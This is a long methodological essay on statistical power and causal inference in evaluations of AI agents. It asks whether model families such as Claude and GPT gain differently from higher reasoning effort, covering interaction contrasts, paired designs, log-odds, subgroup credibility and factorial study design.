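With 100 tasks and a 50% success rate, a score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. An effort effect is the difference between two scores. If the scores come from different sets of tasks, the standard error of an effort effect is √2 times as large, or about 7 points, and that of the interaction contrast, which combines four scores, is twice as large, or 10 points.

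A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the interval for the contrast would be plus or minus 20 points. The true contrast must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 28 points, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The same calculation for the Terminal-Bench example gives a standard error of about 9 points, so the contrast of 12.4 points has an interval from roughly −6 to +30. Claude Sonnet 5 may gain far more from effort than GPT-5.6 Sol, or slightly less.

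### Pairing and repeated runs

Running every setting on the same tasks reduces the noise at no extra cost. Some tasks are hard at both low and high effort, and subtracting the two results task by task removes that shared difficulty. If $r$ is the correlation between the results at the two settings, the standard error of the effect becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{effect}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{low}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{high}}^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_{\text{low}}\,\text{SE}_{\text{high}}}$$

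If each score has a standard error of 5 points and the correlation is 0.5, the paired standard error of the difference is 5 points, compared with 7 unpaired. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is typically about the same as the standard error of one score. Wang didn't compare effort settings, but two settings of one model should agree at least as well as two different models.

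Averaging several runs reduces the noise further. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks, from prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same task. Averaging reduces only the prediction noise, but that is usually the larger part in paired comparisons, so it helps a lot.

The next table shows typical standard errors in percentage points for 100 tasks and a 50% success rate. It assumes that half the variance in single results comes from task difficulty and half from luck, as in Wang's model, and that effort changes the chance of success equally on every task.

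| Design | One score | Effort effect | Interaction contrast | Contrast detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each score, one run each | 5.0 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 28 |
| Same tasks, one run each | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 20 |
| Same tasks, four runs each | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Same tasks, ten runs each | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6 |

Repeating runs makes a single score only slightly more precise, because the choice of tasks still limits its precision. It helps much more with the effect and the contrast. In practice the last two rows are optimistic, because effort helps on some tasks more than others, and more runs can't remove that variation.

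Pairing would probably cut the standard error in the Terminal-Bench example from 9 points to about 6.5. The interval around the 12.4-point contrast would still barely include zero. In FutureSearch's web research test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.5 points and GPT-5 lost 1.5, a contrast of 6 points. With 150 tasks scored once as pass or fail, the standard error would be about 6 points even with pairing. Partial credit or repeated runs would make it smaller.

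In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary by chance. They ran three open models in two harnesses, ten times per configuration, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a power analysis from these data in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Detecting a difference of the same size between two families' gains would take twice as many runs of each configuration, because the variance is twice as large. These figures account only for prediction noise, the variation between runs on the same tasks, so they don't show whether the result would hold on another set of tasks.

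Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token, is not a reliable way to reduce variation in scores. At temperature zero, where the model should always pick its likeliest token, scores still varied about as much. One coding model's average also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the change affected the ability being tested.

**Repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent results.** In Moon's mathematics test, Claude Sonnet 5 with the effort setting left out made five attempts at each of 30 problems and got 137 of 150 answers right. Treating the answers as independent would give a 95% interval of about 87% to 96%. Moon resampled whole problems, keeping the five attempts at each together, and got 81% to 99%, which is nearly twice as wide.

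Related tasks cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Sun and colleagues took four SWE-Bench Pro tasks from each of 11 projects, so a careful analysis would resample whole projects. The 20 Fizzy requests all concern one application, so they can't show how much the effect varies between applications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

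### How many tasks an interaction needs

The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a well-known rule in his 2018 post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. The multiple is relative to the sample that a main effect needs. The main effect here is the average effect of effort over both families. With 100 unpaired tasks per cell, its standard error is 5 points, half that of the interaction contrast. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect.

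Suppose higher effort raises family A's true success rate by 17.5 points and family B's by 10.5. The average gain is 14 points, and the difference between the gains is 7. With 100 tasks per cell, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the average gain but only a 10% chance of detecting the difference. The evaluator would need 1,600 tasks per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

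Studies that do find a significant contrast would also mislead, because they would overestimate its size. With a standard error of 10 points, an estimate has to reach about 20 points to be significant, so if the true difference is 7 points, the significant estimates average about 24. A reader who hears only about the significant results would think the families differ more than three times as much as they do.

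Readers objected that an interaction need not be half the size of the main effect. Gelman agreed that the figure of 16 depends on this assumption, and a second post on the rule (2023) covers the alternatives. If effort adds 30 points in one family and 10 in the other, the contrast equals the average gain, and detecting it takes 4 times the sample needed to detect that gain. If effort adds 40 points in one family and nothing in the other, the contrast is twice the average gain, and the same sample is enough for both. A claim that reasoning helps only one lab's models is therefore easier to test than a claim that it helps one lab's models somewhat more.

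Other writers give rules that look different from Gelman's, mostly because they use different units. According to *Interaction analyses* (2019), an interaction half the size of the main effect needs 4 times the sample, and one a quarter of the size needs 16 times. *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) notes that with one common way of coding the groups, the two effects have equal standard errors but the interaction has a smaller coefficient. In that coding, an interaction "half the size" of the main effect equals the main effect in percentage points, and Gelman's rule also gives 4. *is the power to test an interaction effect less* (2019) likewise concludes that the answer depends on how one defines the main effect.

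If an evaluator plans a study around one family's effort effect instead of the average of two, the standard error of the contrast is only √2 times that of the effect, so a contrast half the size of the effect needs 8 times as many tasks per cell. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives sample sizes for 12 types of interaction instead of one universal multiple. The types differ partly in whether the effect shrinks, disappears or reverses in the second group.

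Small contrasts take large samples to detect, whatever the starting point. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* includes a table of sample sizes for medical trials in which the total rises from 664 people to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks to a quarter of its size.

Agent evaluators have an advantage over medical researchers, because they can pair and repeat. Extending Miller's sample-size formula to four cells, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, gives

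$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(\omega^2 + S/K)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $K$ is the number of runs per task in each cell, and $\delta$ is the contrast to detect. $S$ is the sum of the four cells' average run-to-run variances, and $\omega^2$ is the variance between tasks in the true difference between the families' effects. Suppose $S$ is 0.5, as in the table above, and each family's true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the two families' gains are unrelated, $\omega^2$ is 0.08. Detecting a 10-point contrast then takes about 455 tasks with one run per task in each cell, 161 with four runs, or 102 with ten.

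One run on each of 455 tasks means 1,820 runs in total, while four runs on each of 161 tasks means 2,576. New tasks therefore add more information per run than repeats do. But Terminal-Bench, for example, has only 89 tasks, and once an evaluator has used them all, the only way to reduce the noise further is to repeat them.

### Two published results, tested

GPT-5.6 Sol's total on Terminal-Bench fell from 76 to 73 of 89 tasks between high and xhigh effort. It lost eight tasks and gained five. The other 76 had the same outcome at both settings, so they say nothing about the direction of the change. If effort made no difference, each of the 13 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. McNemar's exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5:

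$$p = 2\sum_{k=8}^{13}\binom{13}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{13} \approx 0.58$$

Chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time. But with only 13 changed tasks, the test can detect only a large effect, so the result doesn't show that xhigh effort is harmless. At least 11 of the 13 would have had to change in the same direction for significance at the 5% level.

The same test can clearly detect a large difference. At xhigh effort, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13 tasks only in the original SWE-Bench Pro and none only in the corrected version. If the two versions were equally hard, the chance of a split that uneven would be about 1 in 4,000.

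The other result is from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which found that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. A sign test treats each comparison as a coin toss. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 about 40% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence even if the comparisons behaved like coin tosses.

The 21 comparisons with equal or lower accuracy are little evidence that accuracy tends to fall, because four of them are ties. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall whenever it changed, the expected count would be 20. Without the ties, there are 17 falls and 15 rises, and a sign test gives a p-value of 0.86. The comparisons also aren't independent, since many share a model, a benchmark or both. The test ignores the size of each change too, so o4-mini's 27-point gain in competitive programming counts as much as a loss of one task.

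Excluding ties, accuracy rose in 9 of 22 comparisons for the Claude models and 6 of 10 for o4-mini. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.45. These counts are therefore no real evidence that the families respond differently, even before accounting for the different effort levels compared in each family.

### Percentage points or log-odds

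Which family gains more can also depend on the scale. Suppose higher effort raises family A from 50% to 60% and family B from 90% to 96%. A gains more in percentage points, 10 against 6. But B's failure rate falls by more than half, from 10% to 4%, while A's falls by only a fifth, from 50% to 40%.

The log-odds of a success rate $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. On this scale, A gains 0.41 and B gains 0.98, so B now appears to respond more.

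On the AIME 2026 problems, with 300 attempts per setting, Sun and colleagues found that raising reasoning effort from low to xhigh increased GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 75.7% to 96.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 96.7% to 99.7%. Luna gained 21 points and Sol gained 3, but their gains in log-odds were about equal, at 2.2 and 2.3. Sol could not have gained 21 points because it started less than 4 points below the maximum.

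Percentage points are most useful to a buyer with a fixed set of tasks, since they show how many more tasks the agent will complete. The share of failures removed is more useful when each failure has serious consequences. Log-odds are better for testing whether two models with different starting scores respond similarly to reasoning, but this assumes that equal steps in log-odds mean equal improvement.

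Log-odds also become unreliable near 0% and 100%. Sol failed once in 300 attempts at xhigh, and one more failure would have cut its log-odds gain from 2.3 to 1.6. At 0% or 100% the log-odds are infinite, so GPT-5.6 Luna's rise from 0 to 16 of 60 Fizzy runs has no finite value without an adjustment. When an evaluator's conclusion depends on the scale, the report should give the results on both. If one family gains and the other loses, they differ on either scale.

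The best way to avoid ceilings and floors is to choose tasks that neither family nearly always solves or nearly always fails. But evaluators shouldn't select the tasks a model failed at low effort and then count its successes on them at high effort. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, it will solve about half of its earlier failures on a second try at the same effort. Evaluators have to select tasks using runs separate from the ones being compared, or bad luck on the first attempt will look like a benefit of reasoning.

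## How to test explanations of a difference between families

An interaction contrast, however precise, shows only that two families respond differently to reasoning effort. The cause is harder to find, because knowing which lab built a model may help predict whether it gains from reasoning without explaining why. There are also only a few labs to compare, no matter how many tasks an evaluator runs.

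### Predicting an effect and causing it

In *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, VanderWeele (2009) distinguishes two ideas that researchers often conflate. Effect modification means that a treatment works better in one group than in another. Causal interaction means that changing a second factor would change how well the treatment works.

Let $Y_e$ be the result of a run at effort setting $e$, and let $Q$ be some feature of the model, coded 1 or 0. The feature is an effect modifier if

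$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{high}} - Y_{\text{low}} \mid Q=1] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{high}} - Y_{\text{low}} \mid Q=0]$$

For causal interaction, let $Y_{e,q}$ be the result if someone set both the effort and the feature. Effort and the feature interact if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{high},1} - Y_{\text{low},1}] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{high},0} - Y_{\text{low},0}]$$

Effect modification compares models as they are. Interaction concerns what would happen to the same models if someone changed the feature.

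VanderWeele's example is a trial of a blood pressure drug whose effect depends on a patient's genes. If the same genes affect hair color, the drug will work better in people with one hair color than in people with another. Hair color then predicts the drug's effect, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change how well the drug works.

A lab's name may predict how a model responds to reasoning effort without causing that response. If Anthropic sold Claude Sonnet 5 to OpenAI, the model would respond to effort exactly as before. A lab can influence the response only through what it does, and at least five of the relevant practices vary together from lab to lab.

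| What differs between labs | Why it could matter for the effort effect | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Practice with tools may make reasoning between actions more useful | Train one base model in two ways |
| Model size | The smaller GPT-5.6 models gained more on DeepSWE | Apply one recipe to several sizes |
| Release date | A newer model may have seen the tasks in training | Use tasks newer than every model |
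| Default harness | A time limit can hide a gain from high effort | Run every model in every harness |
| Effort definition | Claude's setting also changes its tool calls | Control every model in the same way |

When an evaluator sets the effort but uses existing models, the interaction contrast measures only effect modification, not interaction. VanderWeele makes the same point about medical trials, where randomizing the drug does not randomize the patients' other characteristics. Effect modification and interaction are the same only if the comparison accounts for everything that is associated with the model feature being studied and also affects the outcome.

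Two families can also respond equally to effort even though a feature that differs between them affects the response. In another of VanderWeele's examples, a weight-loss drug lowers children's weight by 12 units if they are made to exercise and by 7 if they are not. But the children who exercise most also eat the most sugar, and sugar weakens the drug's effect. In the observed groups, the drug lowers weight by 10 units whether or not the children exercise. Similarly, training with tools could increase the effect of effort in one family while a poorly calibrated effort setting cancels that increase, so equal responses would not show that the training had no effect.

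Someone choosing between Claude and GPT needs to know only about effect modification, because they get all of a model's traits together and want to know how the whole model performs. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a review of 107 studies of effect modification, explains that such studies should not adjust for the other ways in which the groups differ, because those differences are part of what makes the groups respond differently. A developer deciding how to train the next model needs to know about interaction.

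### Splitting an effort effect into parts

Suppose an evaluator has measured effort effects for several families, generations, tasks and harnesses. A hierarchical model treats each measured effect as a sum:

$$\hat{\tau}_j = \mu + a_{\text{family}} + b_{\text{generation}} + c_{\text{task}} + d_{\text{harness}} + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\hat{\tau}_j$ is one measured effect, such as Claude Sonnet 5's 18-point gain on Terminal-Bench from low to xhigh reasoning effort. The average effect is $\mu$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is random error. The other terms are the amounts by which each family, generation, task type and harness raises or lowers the effect. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) describes a similar model for students, in which each school shifts both its students' results and the effect of a treatment.

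The model can separate these terms only if the data include them in different combinations. If every Claude model runs in Claude Code and every GPT model in Codex, adding 5 points to Claude's family term and subtracting 5 from Claude Code's harness term fits the data equally well. The sum also assumes that a harness changes the effort effect by the same amount for every family. If it doesn't, the model needs a separate term for each combination of family and harness, and more data to estimate those terms.

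The analyst must also decide how far to trust each family's own result. Suppose the average gain is 10 points, and family A gained 22 with a standard error of 8. Using 22 ignores what the other families suggest about typical gains, while using 10 assumes that all families are the same. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{estimate for A} = \mu + w\,(\hat{\tau}_A - \mu), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

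In this formula $s$ is the standard error of A's result and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across families. If $\sigma$ is 6 points, $w$ is 0.36 and the estimate for A is about 14. The noisier a result is, the further it moves towards the average, which makes it less likely that a family is singled out because of luck.

With only a few families, though, $\sigma$ can't be estimated precisely. Suppose the effects for four families had a standard deviation of 6 points and no measurement error. If effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for $\sigma$ would still run from 3.4 to 22 points. Across that range, the estimate for family A goes from 12 to 21. An analyst can narrow the range by assuming in advance how much families usually differ, but the estimate then depends partly on that assumption.

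### Why four labs are too few

The shortage of labs matters even more when explaining the difference by a trait. Suppose two of four labs train their models heavily on tool use, and those models gain the most from reasoning effort. A permutation test estimates how often a result this strong would occur if the trait were unrelated to the gains. It reassigns the trait to the labs in every possible way and counts the assignments that fit the gains at least as well as the real one.

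There are only six ways to choose two labs out of four. Even if the real assignment fits best of all, the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, so the result can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The smallest possible p-value depends only on the number of labs:

| Labs, split evenly | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.014 |

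Adding ten thousand tasks would measure each lab's gain more precisely but leave the p-value at 1/6. Adding more models from the same labs wouldn't lower it either if all of a lab's models share the trait. Testing six or eight labs would show only that the trait predicts the gain, not that it causes it, because labs that train heavily on tool use may also have larger models or better harnesses.

### Combining published tests

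Meta-regression looks for moderators by checking whether effect sizes from many studies rise or fall with some feature of the studies, such as average task length. It uses existing results, but a pattern in the averages may not hold for individual tasks, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy.

In this invented example, two benchmarks each have equal numbers of shorter and longer tasks.

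| Benchmark | Gain on its shorter tasks | Gain on its longer tasks | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, tasks average one hour | 8 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| B, tasks average four hours | 20 points | 16 points | 18 points |

In a meta-regression, benchmarks with longer tasks would have larger gains, even though within each benchmark the gains are smaller on longer tasks. Benchmark B might have larger gains because it gives agents good tests to run, rather than because its tasks are longer.

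Having every individual result doesn't always show what caused a difference. *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes an analysis of patient records from three trials of text messages that remind people to take HIV drugs. Messages that patients could answer seemed to work better than messages that only gave information (p = 0.01). But no trial used both kinds, so any other difference between the trials could have been responsible. Pooling every run from FutureSearch's February test and the September test from *Agents on Rails* would have the same weakness, because the model generation and the kind of task both differed between the two tests.

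A safer method is to estimate the difference within each test and then combine the estimates. In the invented example, this gives the correct difference of −4 points in both benchmarks. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a medical analysis of this kind, covering 16 trials of low-intensity treatments for depression. Patients with more severe depression benefited more in 12 of the trials. One trial showed no difference, and in the other three these patients appeared to benefit less, but the intervals were wide. An effort study could calculate the contrast between Claude and GPT separately for each benchmark and harness, then average the contrasts. Many published analyses don't do this. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* cites a review of medical work from 2011 to 2014 in which most of the adequately described analyses mixed differences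 within trials with differences between them.

### What a causal forest can find

A causal forest searches for moderators that nobody has named in advance. Researchers who try many subgroups and report only the most extreme will find differences that are pure chance, and Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed the method partly to allow a wide search without this problem. It estimates the effect of a treatment for cases with a given set of features $x$:

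$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{high}} - Y_{\text{low}} \mid X = x]$$

For an effort study, one version would work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of the runs and divide it into two parts.
2. Use one part to build a decision tree, which sorts runs into small groups by features such as task length or programming language.
3. In each group, use the other part to calculate the success rate at high effort minus the success rate at low effort.
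4. Repeat this for many trees and average their estimates.

Wager and Athey call a tree "honest" if it uses separate data to form groups and to estimate their effects. Otherwise, the same lucky runs could both create a group and make its effect look large. They prove that, with enough data, the estimates from a forest of such trees approach the true effects and have valid confidence intervals.

One condition of the proof is that, among cases with the same features, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how the case would turn out. An evaluator can meet this condition by assigning reasoning effort at random. Another condition is overlap, which means that every kind of case has some chance of getting either treatment. A comparison of no reasoning with high effort fails this condition for Claude Opus 5.5, because users can't turn its reasoning off.

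A forest fitted to data from thousands of varied tasks might show that reasoning effort helps most on long repairs in projects with good tests. It can't show which trait of a lab matters, because all of a lab's runs share that lab's traits.

Athey and Wager ran into the same problem with 76 schools. Their data, simulated from a model of a real trial, covered 10,391 students, some of whom had a lesson meant to persuade them that intelligence can grow. When they treated the students as independent, the forest showed clear differences in how much the lesson helped. When they accounted for students sharing a school, neither of their general tests detected any. They also tested the kind of forest that treats students as independent on schools it had not used, and the apparent differences disappeared.

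Students' average beliefs about intelligence at each school, a moderator the study's organizers had named in advance, predicted the lesson's effect (p = 0.003). After Athey and Wager added the schools' other features, the p-value rose to about 0.10. Four labs are too few for a search through many moderators, since 76 schools were barely enough to support one.

### Judging a subgroup claim

Medicine has a long history of subgroup claims that turned out to be wrong. In a large trial of aspirin for suspected heart attacks, the drug seemed slightly harmful to patients born under Gemini or Libra and very helpful to everyone else. The researchers published this result to show how misleading subgroups can be, but doctors have acted on claims with hardly better evidence. After an early trial in which aspirin seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women, many doctors withheld it from women for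 years. Later studies did not confirm the difference.

Schandelmaier and colleagues built ICEMAN to rate such claims. It has five core questions for a single trial. The following table applies them to FutureSearch's claim that Anthropic is the only frontier lab whose models gain from more reasoning.

| ICEMAN question | Evidence for the claim | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | The 2025 remark had predicted gains for OpenAI instead | Definitely no |
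| Does earlier evidence support it? | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* leaned slightly towards o4-mini over Claude | Little or no support |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | Claude Sonnet 4.6 against GPT-5 gives p ≈ 0.3 | Chance a very likely explanation |
| Did they test only a few modifiers? | Lab, generation and model size could each have made a headline | Unclear |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | A lab is not a point on a scale | Not applicable |

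The p-value comes from the 6-point contrast calculated earlier, which assumes pass-or-fail scoring. The rating for the first question is also debatable because FutureSearch did not make the 2025 prediction, but a claim with no prediction behind it would not be rated much better.

ICEMAN rates a claim's credibility as very low when every applicable answer counts against the claim or is unclear. This rating means there is less than a 25% chance that the difference is real, and the advice is to use the overall effect for every group. For buyers, the closest equivalent is to ignore the lab's name and test the model they plan to use. FutureSearch's data support this, because Claude Opus 4.5 is also an Anthropic model and gained nothing.

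ICEMAN has eight questions for claims based on several trials. One concerns the number of trials in the smallest subgroup, where one or two is rated "very small", the worst rating. If labs take the place of trials, a claim about "only one lab" always has a subgroup of one, so it would get the worst rating no matter how much testing is done.

Some subgroup claims have much stronger support. In a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, the relative risk of bleeding to death was 0.68 for patients treated within an hour of injury, 0.79 for those treated after one to three hours, and 1.44 for those treated later. The interaction test gave p < 0.0001, and the benefit fell steadily with delay. Even so, Schandelmaier and colleagues rate the claim as only moderately credible, partly because there was little earlier evidence for it. In an effort study, the equivalent would be a gain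 that rises steadily with the amount of tool training across many models.

### Adjusting for tokens or trajectory length

Families use different numbers of tokens and actions at the same effort setting. Correcting for this by comparing only runs of similar length can hide a real effect or create a false one, because length is a mediator. Changing the effort setting changes length, which may then affect whether the run succeeds.

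A trial of insulin in intensive care shows how this happens. Intensive treatment seemed to raise deaths among patients who stayed less than three days and lower them among those who stayed longer. However, the treatment also shortened stays. Patients who did not receive it needed a better outlook to leave within three days, so the short-stay patients in the control group were healthier than those in the treatment group. Schandelmaier and colleagues conclude that this imbalance probably produced the difference in deaths.

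The same thing can happen with agents. In this invented example, a model attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones at both low and high effort. At either setting, it solves 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. At low effort, all the easy runs are short and all the hard runs are long. At high effort, half of the easy runs become long as well.

| Effort | Solved in short runs | Solved in long runs | Solved in total |
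|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60 of 100 |
| High | 20 of 25 (80%) | 40 of 75 (53%) | 60 of 100 |

Effort has no effect here, but an analyst who compares runs of similar length finds that it adds 13 points on long runs and subtracts none on short ones. The apparent gain arises because the long runs at high effort include 25 easy tasks.

Adjusting for the number of actions can also remove a real gain. If high effort helps because the agent takes ten more actions and uses them to catch mistakes, comparing runs with the same number of actions removes that benefit. If high effort adds more actions in one family than in another, the adjustment can make the families look the same even though they respond differently.

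Researchers who want to know whether longer runs explain a gain should set the run length themselves. For example, they could limit the number of actions at both low and high effort and see whether the effect of effort shrinks. To test the role of checking, they could run the agent with and without access to tests at each effort setting. Matching families by average token use is also safe, as long as the effort levels are chosen using separate pilot runs.

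### A design that separates the causes

The most direct way to find out whether training causes a difference is to change the training and keep everything else the same. Researchers can do this by making versions of an open-weight model that differ in only one part of their training. Commercial labs don't offer such versions of their own models.

A test could start with one base model and continue its training in two ways, using the same computing power for each. Recipe A could use single-turn problems with checkable answers, and recipe B could use tasks that require tools. The resulting models would have the same size, earlier training data and release date. K2-V2 could be a convenient starting point because it comes with a dataset of mixed reasoning efforts.

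Each model would then run in two harnesses, at three effort levels in each. The same mechanism has to control effort in both models, or they would differ in both their recipe and what "high" means. A cap on reasoning tokens would be simple, but a pilot should confirm that the levels change how much each model reasons.

The tasks should be new, the test environment should contain no copy of the answers, and the runs should take place in random order. Before the first run, the researchers would publish the one contrast that decides the main question:

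$$\delta = (B_{\text{high}} - B_{\text{low}}) - (A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}})$$

Each letter stands for that recipe's average success rate over the two harnesses. With 100 tasks and five runs per task in every combination, the study would need

$$2 \text{ recipes} \times 2 \text{ harnesses} \times 3 \text{ levels} \times 100 \text{ tasks} \times 5 \text{ runs} = 6{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

On the Fizzy features, GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.50 per run at medium effort and $6.60 at max. At those prices, 6,000 runs would cost between $15,000 and $40,000, plus the cost of training the two models. A small open-weight model on short tasks could be much cheaper to run. Leaving out the middle effort level would save 2,000 runs but would miss any levelling off.

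Averaging over the harnesses gives ten runs per task for each recipe and effort level. Under the earlier assumptions about run-to-run noise and variation between tasks, that is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of about 10 points. The study would be less able to show that the contrast depends on the harness. Even if the variation between tasks is the same in both harnesses, the contrast would have to differ between them by about 13 points for the same chance of detection.

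**One model per recipe is still a weak basis for a claim about recipes.** Because training involves chance, two models trained with the same recipe could respond differently to effort. The 6,000 runs would show that these two models differ and that size, date, harness and effort definition don't explain the difference. To show that the recipe is the cause, researchers would have to train several models with each recipe. The permutation limit applies here too, so two models per recipe can't give a p-value below 1/6, while three per recipe can reach 1/20.

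Several studies from 2026 used parts of this design. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort levels in the same harness, but the models differed in everything that varies between labs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested two models from one lab in each of three harnesses but didn't vary effort. The factorial study by Wiedmann and colleagues comes closest to the full design, but it didn't vary effort either, and its main models differed in size rather than training.

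Patel and colleagues bring together fourteen studies by separate teams that extended the same benchmark for industrial maintenance. Each team changed one part of the agent, such as its reasoning mode or how it looked up information, and measured the effect against its own baseline. These studies don't show whether reasoning would have helped more with a better way of looking things up. Testing that would require changing both in the same study.

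### Matching the claim to the evidence

Most published comparisons can't use a design like this, but researchers can still word their results so that readers don't mistake a bundle of differences for a single cause. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It tested agents on office tasks in which a record changes while the agent is working. In one task, the agent approved insurance claims after the policy's payment limit had changed. Each model handled the same ten claims twice, once with no reminder and once with the current policy on screen before approval.

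| Model | Correct without the policy on screen | Correct with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.008 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.06 |

Showing the policy appeared to help Anthropic's Sonnet but not Google's Gemini, but Kadu and colleagues do not attribute this difference to the lab. They write that the rows in their results "describe model–invoker configurations, not vendor effects". The lab was not the only difference, because Gemini received each screen image directly, while the Claude models had to open it as a file. About Gemini's result, they write that "this is not evidence of no effect". They also make no claim about whether showing the policy helps Opus, which had no failures to fix.

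A direct comparison supports their caution. The display fixed eight claims for Sonnet and five for Gemini, a difference that is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.35). Kadu and colleagues report that Sonnet's own gain was significant under the plan for that experiment, but not after a later correction for all twelve of the paper's tests (p = 0.08).

When the policy wasn't on screen, Opus looked it up again after the change in all ten runs, and Sonnet did so in only one. That looks like the reason Opus did better, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned agents to look again, so they treat the pattern only as a description of what the agents did. They also wrote the possible interpretations before they had the results, then used the results to choose which one went into the paper.

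The claims below run from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This model gained on this benchmark in this harness | Repeated runs of the same tasks at two stated effort settings, with an interval for the gain that excludes zero |
| This model gains on this kind of work | The same result on several benchmarks and in more than one harness, with no leaked answers and no limit that cuts off one setting more often |
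| These two models respond differently | An interaction contrast for the same effort settings, with an interval that excludes zero and a check on both percentage points and log-odds |
| These two families respond differently | The same contrast for several models and generations in each family, with models rather than runs as the units |
| Models with a certain kind of training gain more | At least six labs, split evenly, or many models whose training is known |
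| That training causes the larger gain | Several models per recipe from the same base, crossed with effort and harness |
| Extra checking explains the gain | An experiment that sets the amount of checking separately from effort |
| Reasoning raises agentic capability | Gains across labs, generations, harnesses and kinds of work, including new tasks that nobody used to choose the settings |

The last claim is about work that no benchmark contains, so it also needs evidence that benchmark results carry over to that work. Results don't always carry over to new tasks. Patel and colleagues describe a contest with 149 teams on the maintenance benchmark, in which organizers compared teams' ranks on public and hidden tasks. The correlation was 0.69 for planning, across 20 ranked teams, but −0.13 for carrying out the plans, across 13 teams, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.45. For carrying out plans,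 then, the public ranking gave no clear indication of which agents would do best on new tasks.
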